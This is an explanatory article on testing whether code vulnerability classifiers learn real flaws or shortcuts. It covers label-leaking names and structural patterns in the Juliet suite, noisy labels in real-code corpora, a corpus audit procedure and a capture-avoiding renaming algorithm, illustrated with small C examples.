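# Testing whether a classifier learned the concept or the words: evaluation sets built by semantics-preserving code obfuscation

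## Concepts, lexical cues and why program code makes a good test

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an outside attacker could exploit, and a patch is the change that repairs it. A vulnerability classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to label source code as vulnerable or not vulnerable. To measure how well it works, its developers keep some labelled examples out of training and count how many of them it labels correctly. People usually treat a high count on this held-out set as evidence that the classifier can recognise vulnerable code.

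A classifier's high score on held-out code may show only that it learned to spot a word. Juliet is a synthetic suite of vulnerable and repaired programs from NIST, the US standards institute, sorted by CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard numbered list of types of software flaw). Researchers who turn Juliet into training data commonly label functions tagged "bad" as 1 and those tagged "good" as 0, as *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) does. If the tag stays in the function's name, a classifier can get every held-out function right by looking for the word "bad", without any notion of a buffer or a memory leak. The same classifier would find almost no vulnerabilities in code from a real project, where hardly anyone names a function "bad".

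Real code has subtler versions of this. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023) gave CodeBERT, a language model for code, a short C function with a memory leak. The model assigned a probability of 0.95 that the function was vulnerable. They then renamed the variables `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0` and changed nothing else. The probability fell to 0.23, although the leak was still there. They had chosen the new names from those common in the safe functions of the training data. When they chose names at random, the scores of the models they tested hardly changed, so the result of such a test depends a good deal on the choice of names.

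The problem persists in larger models. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five large language models by training them further on labelled vulnerability data. Without training in explicit reasoning, the models scored well when the safe examples were unrelated functions, but raised many false alarms when they were patched versions of the vulnerable functions.

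### Terms and notation

The concept is the property the label should track, for example "this function can write past the end of a buffer". A lexical cue is a word in an identifier, comment, string or file name that predicts the label but does not affect what the program does. An identifier is a name the programmer gives to a variable, function or similar element. A shortcut is any feature, lexical or structural, that predicts the label in one corpus without being part of the concept.

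A lexical cue is only one kind of shortcut. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examines VulDeePecker, a neural network that sees code only after preprocessing has replaced the variable names with generic ones. Other features of the training data still correlated with the labels. Of the 116 character arrays with a size of 32, 115 were in snippets without a vulnerability. A simple linear classifier that used only short runs of tokens reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the same data, against 0.984 for the network. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Renaming variables would not have exposed a shortcut like the array size.

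For the rest, a little notation helps. Let x be a program and c(x) its true label. Let f be the classifier and f(x) its answer. The letter f can stand for a language model that answers a prompt, for a fine-tuned model, or for a probe, which is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text). Let T be a transformation that rewrites programs and leaves their labels true:

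c(T(x)) = c(x) for every program x in the held-out set.

The quantity of interest is the gap between two accuracies on the same programs:

gap = (share of programs with f(x) = c(x)) − (share of programs with f(T(x)) = c(x)).

The gap is a net figure. If renaming turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the gap is zero, though twenty answers changed.

Let w be the rule "answer vulnerable if the function's name contains *bad*". In a corpus where every vulnerable function has that word in its name and no safe function does, w(x) = c(x) for every item. A classifier that follows w and a classifier that detects the flaw will then both score 100% on the held-out set. Adding a million more functions from the same source would not break the tie, because it comes from how people built the corpus.

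A transformation T can separate the rule w from a classifier that detects the flaw when both score 100% on the original code. Suppose half the functions are vulnerable. If T replaces every function name with a neutral placeholder, w always answers "not vulnerable" and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. If T instead swaps the words "good" and "bad", w is wrong on every item and scores zero. The classifier that detects the flaw stays at 100% in both cases. Most corpora are less extreme, but the problem remains in a milder form. Where cue and label agree in 95% of items, a classifier that follows the cue still scores 95%, and a reader who sees only the headline score would probably not suspect a problem.

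*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) makes the same point with a small network trained to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. Testing on new images with the same arrangement would not show which rule the network had learned. When the stars and moons appeared in other positions, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned position. A change like this between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called a distribution shift. The renamed set (the held-out programs after T) is a deliberate distribution shift that alters one family of features and keeps the rest fixed.

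### Why code suits the test

The test depends on the condition c(T(x)) = c(x), which is hard to guarantee for ordinary language. A paraphrase only roughly preserves the meaning of an English sentence, and people disagree about how closely. For example, they may disagree about whether "The actor was helped by the judge" contradicts "The actor helped the judge" or merely leaves it open. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found this distinction unclear often enough, even in simple sentences generated from templates, that they merged the two labels into one.

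Programs are different because the definition of the programming language fixes what a program does. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, point to compilers, which routinely rewrite code into quite different forms while preserving what it computes. Renaming is about the simplest such rewrite. An experimenter can rename a function's local variable at its definition and at every use, and the program will behave exactly as before as long as the new name does not collide with another. Programmers call this alpha-renaming. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a test framework on it. They confirm each rewrite mechanically by checking that the syntax trees of the two versions are identical apart from the names, a check that does not exist for paraphrases.

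The leaking C function shows a limit to this exactness. It calls `av_malloc` to allocate memory and `av_freep` to release it, but both routines are defined elsewhere, so a reader who sees only this function knows what they do from their names. Rahman and colleagues therefore count these two names among the causes of the correct label and treat only the variable names as spurious. If `av_freep` is renamed `func0`, the program, suitably linked, still leaks, but the snippet no longer contains the information a reader would need to see the leak.

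A reader is not wrong to use names, since programmers choose them to inform other programmers. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which descriptive names helped people find defects faster, and other work in which misleading landmarks in code gave them false first impressions. A model that learned from human code would lose good evidence if it ignored names altogether. The important question is how far its answer still follows the code when the names are missing or misleading.

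### Where the method comes from

The oldest ancestor of these evaluation sets is metamorphic testing, a technique for finding bugs in ordinary software. Testers often lack an oracle, meaning a practical way to know the right output for a given input. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking relations between outputs instead. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large undirected network. It is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest, but the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program in both directions and compare the distances. If they differ, the program has a bug, but a match raises confidence only a little and doesn't prove the program correct.

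In metamorphic testing, a model of code should make the same prediction for a program and its behaviour-preserving rewrite. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of this kind in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* and found the literature fragmented, partly because researchers describe the same idea as adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples or obfuscation. A test that checks only for matching predictions is convenient because it needs no labels, but a classifier that calls every function safe will always pass it. Labelled held-out data lets researchers check that predictions are correct as well as stable.

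The idea that a dataset can contain unintended clues to its labels took hold in research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the large training sets. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be very hard without the premise, but the classifier got 67% right on SNLI, one of the main datasets, where always giving the most common answer gets 34%. On a second dataset, MultiNLI, it got about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common answer.

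The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote contradictions using "nobody", "no" or "never", and since many of the photographs used for SNLI showed dogs, "cat" also became a sign of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items, 72.7% on the hard ones and 86.5% overall. They also warned that deleting easy items doesn't solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels. Filtering a code corpus carries the same risk.

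These artefacts have persisted. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports them in inference data written by language models instead of crowd workers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction in SNLI.

McCoy and colleagues built the HANS dataset to test whether models rely on shortcuts. They suspected that models assume a premise implies any sentence made of its own words. This assumption is usually right in MultiNLI's training set, where they counted 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which fit this assumption or one of two narrower variants, and half of which contradict it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply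 "The doctor paid the actor". Four models with high scores on MultiNLI were nearly perfect on the pairs that fit the assumption. On the pairs that contradict it, most of their accuracies were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%.

A score that far below chance is more informative than a merely poor one. A model that is guessing scores close to 50%, while a model that follows the wrong rule scores near zero on items where that rule gives the wrong answer. Code researchers can build the same kind of set by giving safe functions alarming names and vulnerable functions reassuring ones.

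### Reconstructing rewritten programs

Ahmed and colleagues applied this style of test to models of code and got a more favourable result. Earlier studies had mostly trained probes on such models. Ahmed and colleagues instead used the task the models had been trained on, filling in a blank, but with programs whose form had changed.

Their main rewrite, the block swap, exchanges the two branches of a conditional statement and changes the condition so that the code still does the same job. For example, a function that returns true if `a == b` and false otherwise becomes one that returns false if `a != b` and true otherwise. The model then has to predict the operator, which is hidden. A model that tracks what the function computes should answer `!=`, while one that has only memorised which operator is usual will repeat `==`. In a second rewrite, the operand swap, `a > b` becomes `b < a`. The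 researchers removed cases where a change in the order of evaluation might alter behaviour, which left 1,425 block swaps and 9,126 operand swaps in Java. They then repeated both tests with local variables renamed to `var1`, `var2` and so on.

The results for GraphCodeBERT, the strongest of the three models they tried, were as follows.

| Rewrite | Local variable names | Correct on original | Correct on rewrite | Correct on both |
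|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block swap | as written | 87.97% | 68.34% | 65.19% |
| Block swap | placeholders | 88.12% | 67.89% | 64.64% |
| Operand swap | as written | 95.32% | 92.14% | 90.66% |
| Operand swap | placeholders | 94.65% | 87.54% | 86.11% |

RoBERTa, a similar model trained only on English text, got both versions of a block swap right in 1.88% of cases. None of a thousand simulations of guessing by operator frequency scored above 38%. Renaming barely lowered GraphCodeBERT's score on the original programs, but after an operand swap it lowered the score by about a further four and a half points. This hints that the model relies more on names when the surrounding code is unfamiliar.

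Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models learn a robust representation of what code computes, but their breakdown by operator suggests a narrower conclusion. Most of the block swaps involve `==` and `!=`, and the model still found the right operator in about 80% of those cases after the swap. On the four ordering operators (`<`, `<=`, `>` and `>=`), it was right in 143 of 245 cases before the swap and 56 of 245 after it. It often got the direction of the comparison right but was wrong about whether to include equality. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of `<=` and `>=` in the original conditions. That is plausible, but the test was supposed to rule out sensitivity to how often a symbol occurs.

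Familiarity also affected GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on block swaps. With the original names in place, it got both versions of a swap right about 85% of the time when both conditions appeared somewhere in its training corpus, and 53% of the time when neither did. Since 53% is well above guessing, memory of the exact condition cannot fully explain the results. The task also differs from vulnerability detection. The model has to fill in one missing operator with the rest of the function in view, and it could do that well without being able to tell whether the function leaks memory.

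## How vulnerability corpora give away their labels

### Inside one Juliet test case

A classifier trained on Juliet can find the label in many places besides the function's name. In the test case `CWE121_Stack_Based_Buffer_Overflow_dest_char_alloca_cat_51`, the vulnerable version allocates two buffers, one for 50 characters and one for 100. It points a variable named `data` at the smaller buffer and passes it to a second function, which copies in 99 characters and an end marker, overwriting memory past the end of the buffer. The safe version differs only in pointing `data` at the larger buffer, where the text just fits.

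A reader who cannot trace a pointer through the code can still tell the two versions apart by their words. The table lists the markers in this test case and a few that appear only in other test cases.

| Place | Vulnerable version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Main function | name ends in `_bad` | name ends in `_good` |
| Other functions | `badSink` | `goodG2B`, `goodG2BSink` |
| Buffer in use | `dataBadBuffer` | `dataGoodBuffer` |
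| Comment at the key line | starts with FLAW | starts with FIX |
| Preprocessor directive | `#ifndef OMITBAD` | `#ifndef OMITGOOD` |
| Class name (some C++ cases) | `BadClass` | `GoodClass` |
| File name (some C++ cases) | ends in `_bad.cpp` | ends in `_good1.cpp` |
| Printed string | "Calling bad()..." | "Calling good()..." |

The preprocessor directives let a user compile the file with only one of the two versions in it. Strings can also leak the label in less obvious ways. *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite* (Black, 2018) reproduces, for another reason, a Java test case that opens a file called "badSink.txt".

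The CWE number in the names is a subtler marker. If the task is to name the type of flaw, the number is the answer. The number can also help a classifier separate vulnerable from safe code, even though the names of both main functions contain it. In C, the repaired code is usually in functions with short names without the number, such as `goodG2B`, and the main safe function only calls them. A researcher who splits Juliet into single functions may well discard that wrapper. Most of the remaining functions whose names start with "CWE" are then vulnerable, and deleting the words "good" and "bad" does not change that.

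C++ test cases name their functions `bad()` and `good()` and put them in a namespace (a named container for code) unique to the test case, so the namespace name has to be removed along with the function names.

### Why the naming was harmless at first

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote Juliet to test static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it. The NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++ User Guide* (2012) describes two problems with testing these tools on ordinary software. Somebody has to check whether each reported flaw is real, and often cannot be sure in a reasonable time. Nobody has a full list of the flaws either, so nobody can count the ones a tool missed. The NSA solved both problems by writing programs with known flaws in known places. *The Juliet 1.1 C/C++ and Java Test Suite* (Boland and Black, 2012) explains that most test cases also include similar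 code without the flaw, to test whether a tool can tell the difference.

The NSA chose the function names so that a simple text pattern can pick out each kind of function, which makes the scoring automatic. A warning in a "bad" function counts as a detection, and one in a "good" function counts as a false alarm. In some test cases the two versions need exactly the same helper function, but the NSA still wrote it twice, under a bad name and a good name, to keep the scoring easy.

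None of this helps a static analyser, which applies rules its developers wrote about how data moves through a program and treats a function called `bad` like any other. The problem began when researchers used the suite as training data. The user guide doesn't warn about this, though it does caution that the test cases are simpler than natural code and may inflate a tool's results.

### Two patterns that survive renaming

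Most researchers who train on Juliet know about the names and remove them. *Evaluating Biased Synthetic Data Effects on Large Language Model-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (Germano, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven earlier studies that used Juliet or its parent collection, the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD). Six had replaced names with placeholders. It reports that none had looked for giveaways in the structure of the code.

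Germano and colleagues used version 1.3 of the C and C++ suite, which has 64,099 vulnerable programs and as many repaired ones. They used the preprocessor directives to split each test case into a vulnerable file and a safe file. They then deleted the comments and renamed every function and variable whose name contained a giveaway word to `FUN0`, `FUN1`, `VAR0` and so on. After these changes, they noticed two patterns that did not depend on words.

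The keywords `static void` appeared in 99.7% of the safe files and 8.3% of the vulnerable ones. The other pattern, called the cascade, is a function that only calls other functions, such as a `FUN2` that calls `FUN0` and then `FUN1`. It appeared in 99.6% of the safe files and 0.01% of the vulnerable ones.

Both patterns follow from design rules in the user guide that the NSA published in 2012, so a reader thinking about machine learning could have predicted them. The main safe function may contain only calls to the functions that hold the repaired code, which produces the cascade. Hundreds of files contain a function named `goodG2B`, so these functions are declared `static`, which in C makes them visible only inside their own file and prevents name collisions.

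It is easy to work out how far such a pattern can carry a classifier. Suppose a pattern occurs in a share a of the safe files and a share b of the vulnerable ones, and that half the files are vulnerable. The rule "safe if the pattern is present, otherwise vulnerable" then has

accuracy = (a + (1 − b)) / 2.

For `static void` this gives 95.7%, and for the cascade 99.8%.

Germano and colleagues then trained one copy of CodeBERT on data with both patterns left in and another on data with both removed. Neither dataset contained names or comments. They tested each model on both kinds of data.

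| Training data | Accuracy, patterns present | Accuracy, patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns left in | 99.6% | 63.0% |
| Patterns removed | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The 99.6% in the first row is about what the cascade rule alone would give. The comparison is rough because CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to cut longer files into overlapping pieces.

With the patterns removed, the same model still flagged 99.6% of the vulnerable items (its recall), but only 54.7% of the items it flagged were vulnerable (its precision). The high recall is a symptom of the shortcut. Both patterns mark safe code, and the model had learned to classify code as safe when they were present and vulnerable when they were absent. Without them, it classified most code as vulnerable, including many safe items.

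The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 45% of the test items were vulnerable, perhaps because the code was cut into pieces. On that basis, the model wrongly flagged about two thirds of the safe items, and its 63% accuracy was eight percentage points better than answering "safe" every time. Reporting recall alone would have hidden this failure.

The drop is more striking because Germano and colleagues tested this model on the entire cleaned dataset, which contains the programs it had trained on, minus the patterns. It still could not recognise the safe programs.

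The same detail weakens the result that the paper presents as most encouraging. The paper interprets the 98.6% in the second row as a sign that the model trained on cleaned data had learned to identify the flaws themselves. But that figure comes from testing on the entire uncleaned dataset, and the model had already seen most of those programs in cleaned form.

### What the cleaned data still contains

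The 98.5% is a fairer figure because it comes from the fifth of the cleaned data that the model did not train on. It may still reflect clues that the cleaning missed rather than knowledge of the flaws. Germano and colleagues print one cleaned pair, the buffer overflow described above, and report seeing no remaining pattern apart from the flaw.

The listing may contain an exception. `dataBadBuffer` has become `VAR0` and `dataGoodBuffer` has become `VAR1`. Apart from a marker at the flaw's position, which the researchers remove before training, the two programs differ only in one assignment, which is `data = VAR0` in the vulnerable program and `data = VAR1` in the safe one.

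The variables seem to be numbered in order of appearance, and the test case declares the bad buffer first. If other test cases built on this template do the same, `VAR0` still means "bad" and `VAR1` still means "good". A model could then label the pair correctly without comparing 50 with 100. This is an inference from a single listing, and Germano and colleagues did not test it. The numbering would be a residual cue, meaning a shortcut that survives a rewrite or that the rewrite creates.

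This token also carries the real difference between the programs. A model that follows the pointer has to read it too, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model followed the pointer or relied on the placeholder's number. Numbering the placeholders randomly in each program would remove the cue. Another test is to swap the two sizes, so that `VAR0` has room for 100 characters and `VAR1` for 50. This makes the vulnerable program safe and the safe one vulnerable. A model that compares sizes would change both its answers, but one that relies on the number would keep them and get both wrong.

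Renaming also leaves constants unchanged. Thousands of Juliet's safe versions remove the flaw by substituting a fixed value, which Black, who maintained the suite at NIST, calls its most widespread problem. In one integer overflow case, the vulnerable code reads a number from the user and adds one to it, while one of the safe versions sets `data = 2` and then adds one. Test cases for nineteen types of flaw use `data = "foo"` in the same way. The constant does make these programs safe, but a classifier can learn to associate `data = 2` with the label "safe" without learning what an overflow is. Programmers rarely repair real code this way, so that association would be of little use elsewhere.

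The way the researchers divided the data adds to the doubt. Version 1.2 of the suite had 61,387 C and C++ test cases but only 1,617 distinct flaws, or about 38 test cases for each. Test cases for the same flaw repeat the same lines inside different wrappers, such as a condition like `if (5 == 5)` that always holds. With a random split into 80% training and 20% test data, each test program would have about 30 close variants in the training data. A model could plausibly reach 98.5% just by memorising which lines go with which label for each flaw, by reading the placeholder numbers, or by comparing buffer sizes. Germano and colleagues accept in their discussion of limitations that clues they overlooked may remain and may inflate the score.

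### Other ways of cleaning Juliet

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained a language model with seven billion parameters to write out an analysis of a piece of code before giving a verdict. Part of their training data and all of their Java test data came from Juliet. For C and C++ they

- kept either the vulnerable or the safe blocks of each file and deleted the directives around them,
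- removed all comments,
- gave random names to functions whose names contained words like "good" or "bad",
- deleted CWE identifiers, and also "good" and "bad" in variable names and print statements,
- replaced every namespace with the same fixed string.

For Java, they also removed the package declaration from each file. They replaced class, method and variable names that contained "cwe", "good", "bad" or "G2B" with random seven-character strings, and did the same to text in output statements.

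Random names avoid the problem with `VAR0` and `VAR1`. Deleting a word from a variable name is riskier because, taken literally, it would turn both `dataBadBuffer` and `dataGoodBuffer` into `dataBuffer`, removing the only difference between the two versions. How the researchers prevented this is unclear from the description.

Their list does not mention `static` functions or the cascade either. Since they kept whole blocks of safe code, both patterns probably stayed in the C and C++ data. One of their main results is that the model reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.870 on Java with no Java in its training data. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that it can transfer what it learned to a new language. But the Java programs come from the same suite as some of the C programs and have the same division into one flawed function and several repaired ones,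 so a structural shortcut might also transfer.

One of their comparisons is evidence against that explanation. A version of the model trained without the written analysis reached only 0.727 on Java, not far above the 0.690 the model scored before any of this training. If a shortcut from the C data explained the result, this version should have learned it too.

### A negative control

A researcher can also test for leaks with items that a classifier could label correctly only by using a leak. Brust, Sonnekalb and Gruner (2021) did this in *ROMEO* with a compiled version of Juliet. They compiled the test cases to machine code, which removed the comments, and then converted the result to assembly language, a readable listing of the processor's instructions. They replaced the names of functions defined in the test cases with random codes but kept the names of library functions such as `memcpy`.

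They were unusually alert to labels leaking through the structure of the data. Each function in their data comes with the code of the functions it calls. They noticed that in some test cases the presence of this extra code alone distinguished the main safe function from the main vulnerable one, so they dropped all the main safe functions. Those functions contain the cascade, which Germano and colleagues described four years later as a pattern no earlier study had dealt with.

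Brust and colleagues used CWE-546, "suspicious comment", as a control. In these test cases the flaw is the comment itself, for instance a note that the code has a bug. Compilation removes the comment, so nothing in the input shows which version is vulnerable. The test set had 31 such items, 6 vulnerable and 25 safe. Without leakage, the best strategy is to answer "safe" every time, which gets 80.6% right. A score clearly above that would have meant the label was leaking through some other channel. CodeBERT, trained on this data, scored 77.4% on these items, against 96.9% on the whole test set. Brust and colleagues call this a strong indication that the model exploits no leak.

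The idea is excellent and deserves wider use, but the evidence is weaker. With 31 items, a score of 77.4% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 89%. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a model that recognised all 6 vulnerable items and raised 7 false alarms would also score 77.4% (24 of 31), and that pattern would point to a leak. The counts of each kind of error, or an AUROC, would have been better evidence. The control also covers only leaks that occur in the CWE-546 cases, so it cannot detect a constant like `data = 2` that reveals the label in overflow cases.

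Another of their experiments is a second control, with more items. They retrained the model on each function without the code of the functions it calls. In one group of test cases, data passes between functions in different files, so one function alone often does not contain the answer. Accuracy in this group fell from 99.2% to 66.2%, and in four similar groups it fell to between 65.7% and 72.3%. Accuracy hardly changed in test cases where everything happens inside one function. A model that needs the relevant code to answer should behave this way. But the model could still have relied on a shortcut in the called functions, because removing their code would have removed the shortcut too.

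### Corpora of real code

Other corpora use code from real projects, where vulnerabilities aren't marked with FLAW comments. Their builders usually find changes that fixed a vulnerability and label the earlier version of every function those changes touched as vulnerable. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) examined three popular corpora of this kind, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each, and two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking them.

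Only 39 of the 100 BigVul functions actually contained the vulnerability, compared with 47 for Devign and 65 for DiverseVul. Some of the wrong labels came from changes unrelated to security. This was the most common cause in Devign, whose makers had searched for keywords in commit messages. Other wrong labels came from side effects of a genuine fix. If a programmer fixes an overflow by adding a size parameter to a function, every function that calls it must change too, and the corpus then labels all the callers as vulnerable.

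None of the 151 genuinely vulnerable functions could be recognised as vulnerable from the function alone. For example, a function in the machine learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function, which the corpus does not include. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a context in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded with 82. Altogether, 233 of the 241 functions did not contain enough information to tell whether they were vulnerable.

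Yet published classifiers score well on these corpora. To see how they might do so, Risse and colleagues trained a simple model (gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees) only on how many times each word occurs in a function, with no information about word order.

| Corpus | Measure | Word counts | Best published model | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | F1 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
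| Devign | F1 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Devign | accuracy | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| DiverseVul | F1 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The last column gives the score for answering "vulnerable" every time or, in the accuracy row, "safe" every time. It is not in the paper, but follows from the share of vulnerable functions in each corpus. On Devign, word counts have a slightly worse F1 score than a constant answer, and the best published model has only a slightly better one. Accuracy is more informative. On that measure, word counts improve on the constant answer by about two thirds as much as the published model does. On DiverseVul, word counts are nearly useless.

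The strongest evidence comes from BigVul, where only about 39% of the functions labelled vulnerable really are. Measured against these labels, a perfect vulnerability detector would have a recall of about 39% and an F1 score of at most 0.56, yet a classifier that counts words scores 0.86. Much of what high-scoring models have learned on BigVul must therefore concern how the labels were produced.

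Risse and colleagues did not identify which words were responsible. One possible source is the wrongly labelled callers, which all contain the name of the function that gained the new parameter. That name could predict the label "vulnerable" in any test function from the same repair. Duplicates shared by the training and test data may also contribute. In either case, the cue would be an ordinary name that a search for words like "bad" would not find.

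The experiment shows that a model can score well on these corpora while ignoring what the code does. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the published models work this way, although elsewhere in the paper they call such correlations the only plausible explanation. On DiverseVul, the gap between 0.11 and 0.48 means that the best model uses something other than word counts, which could be knowledge of dangerous code or a more elaborate shortcut.

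The missing context also limits what a renamed test set can show. If a function lacks the information that decides its label, a classifier cannot work out the label by analysing the function. A drop in its score after renaming would still reveal a lexical cue, but a steady score would be hard to interpret because the input contained little of the information needed to apply the concept.

### Auditing a corpus before reuse

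The cases above suggest a procedure for building a renamed set from an existing corpus. The order of the steps matters because the early ones take little work and can rule a corpus out.

1. Read how the corpus came about. For synthetic code, look for rules that apply to only one of the two labels, as with Juliet's `static` functions. For real code, find out what made a function count as vulnerable.

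2. Record the version and look up its known faults. Black reports that 5,200 C test cases for command injection in Juliet 1.2 had to change before they contained the flaw on Unix systems. Version 1.3 still has 432 files in which the "safe" code checks for overflow incorrectly.

3. Check a random sample of labels by hand, from both classes. For each function, decide whether the label is right and whether the input contains enough to tell. A hundred functions per class will do to find problems as large as those in BigVul. If most of the labels fail either check, choose another corpus, because renaming cannot repair them.

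4. Search the exact text that the classifier will receive for words that name the label. Include file paths, comments, strings, directives, namespaces and class names. Do this even for a copy that someone else has prepared. Some ready-made copies of Juliet still open each program with a comment that gives the CWE number and describes the bad source, while at least one compiled copy has replaced all function names.

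5. Count how often each token and each short run of tokens occurs in vulnerable and in safe items, and sort the list by the difference. The formula given earlier turns each difference into the accuracy of a one-line rule. A count like this would have put `static void` near the top of the list for Juliet. The cascade is harder to catch, because it is a shape and not a fixed phrase, so count simple structural features as well, such as the number of functions in a file and the number that contain only calls.

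6. Train deliberately limited classifiers on the same training and test data as the real one. Useful inputs are word counts, names alone, and length alone. Report their scores next to the best constant answer on the same measure. A limited classifier that comes close to the real one shows that the corpus cannot tell the two apart. Words such as `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking its length, are legitimate evidence of danger, so look at which words the classifier relies on before calling its success a shortcut.

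7. Clean the corpus, then repeat steps 4 to 6 on the result. Germano and colleagues could see the cascade clearly only after they had replaced the names, and their numbered placeholders may have created a new cue. Draw placeholders at random for each program.

8. Include a negative control. Pick items whose label depends on something that the input no longer contains, such as a deleted comment or a function in another file. Use a few hundred if possible, and report the AUROC with its margin of error. A value clearly above 0.5 means that the label is still leaking.

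9. If a suspicious pattern remains, train one model with it and one without it, and test both on programs that neither has seen in any form. A large drop for the model trained with the pattern, like the fall from 99.6% to 63.0%, shows that it relied on the pattern. If neither score moves, that particular pattern did little, though the model may still depend on another that nobody has thought to remove.

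## Removing names without changing what the program does

After auditing a corpus, an experimenter can build the renamed set. A renaming tool has to identify which occurrences of a word refer to the same thing and change only those. Find-and-replace in a text editor is too crude because the same word can name different things in a program, appear inside a string, or form part of a longer word.

### The renaming algorithm

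1. Parse the program. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, which shows whether each word is a name, a keyword, a literal (a number or string written directly in the code) or part of a comment.

2. Resolve each name to its binding, the declaration that gives it its meaning at that point. *Capture-Avoiding and Hygienic Program Transformations (incl. Proofs)* (2014) represents the result as a name graph, which links each use of a name to its declaration.

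3. Decide which names are eligible. A name qualifies if the program itself defines it and nothing looks it up by its spelling from outside the program or while the program runs.

4. Draw the new names. Different names must get different replacements, and no replacement may be a keyword or a name that already occurs in the program.

5. Rewrite every definition together with all its uses, in a single pass. A tool that swaps "good" and "bad" in two passes would first turn every "good" into "bad" and then every "bad" into "good", leaving only "good".

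6. Delete the comments, neutralise the strings and print the code in a standard layout. If the classifier also receives a file path or a description, apply the same mapping there. Shen and colleagues did this for function names in descriptions of code, although only 2 of their 600 descriptions contained one.

The following C function copies a name into a buffer without checking the name's length. A name of 16 or more characters, plus the end marker, runs past the end of the buffer.

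```c
/* FLAW: no check on the length of name */
void log_user_bad(const char *name) {
    char unsafe_buf[16];
    strcpy(unsafe_buf, name);
    printf("unsafe copy: %s\n", unsafe_buf);
}
```

| Name | Binding | Eligible | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `log_user_bad` | function in this program | yes | `func412` |
| `name` | parameter | yes | `var087` |
| `unsafe_buf` | local variable | yes | `var305` |
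| `strcpy`, `printf` | C library | no | unchanged |

The output is:

```c
void func412(const char *var087) {
    char var305[16];
    strcpy(var305, var087);
    printf("xxxxxx xxxx: %s\n", var305);
}
```

The tool also has to change every call to `log_user_bad` elsewhere in the program.

Replacing the string takes more care than replacing the names. The new function prints a different message, so strictly speaking its behaviour has changed, but its label is still correct. The replacement keeps the original length and the code `%s`, which marks where the name goes. Length matters because some programs overflow a buffer by copying a fixed string into it, and a shorter string could remove the overflow. Strings that serve as file names, commands or search keys should stay unchanged unless the tool can also change everything that depends on them.

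The rule in step 4 that different names need different replacements also preserves the concept the classifier is meant to learn. Chirkova and Troshin (2020), in *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning*, criticise the common practice of replacing all rare names with one shared token. In one of their examples, a program opens a file as `myfp` but tries to read from `myfnm`, which holds only the file's name. If both names become the same token, nobody can see the bug.

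### Capture, libraries and reflection

A careless choice of new name can change a program without causing an error. Consider a global variable and a function that uses it:

```c
int limit = 10;
int room(int used) { return limit - used; }
```

If a function returns `limit - used` and a tool renames its parameter `limit` to `used`, the function now returns `used - used`. Both names refer to the parameter, so the result is always zero. This mistake, called variable capture, doesn't cause a compiler error.

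*Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (Cohen, 2016) gives checks that prevent renaming a global variable from changing what a C program does. A renaming tool may reuse the name of a function's parameter as long as that function never mentions the global variable. The tool must not rename `main`, where a C program starts, or volatile variables, which a program shares with the outside world. Cohen proved in the proof assistant Coq that a renaming that passes the checks preserves the program's possible behaviours. The proof assumes that no linked library uses the old or the new name. If a library sets a global variable `a` and the tool renames it to `b` only in the main program, the library and the program no longer share the variable.

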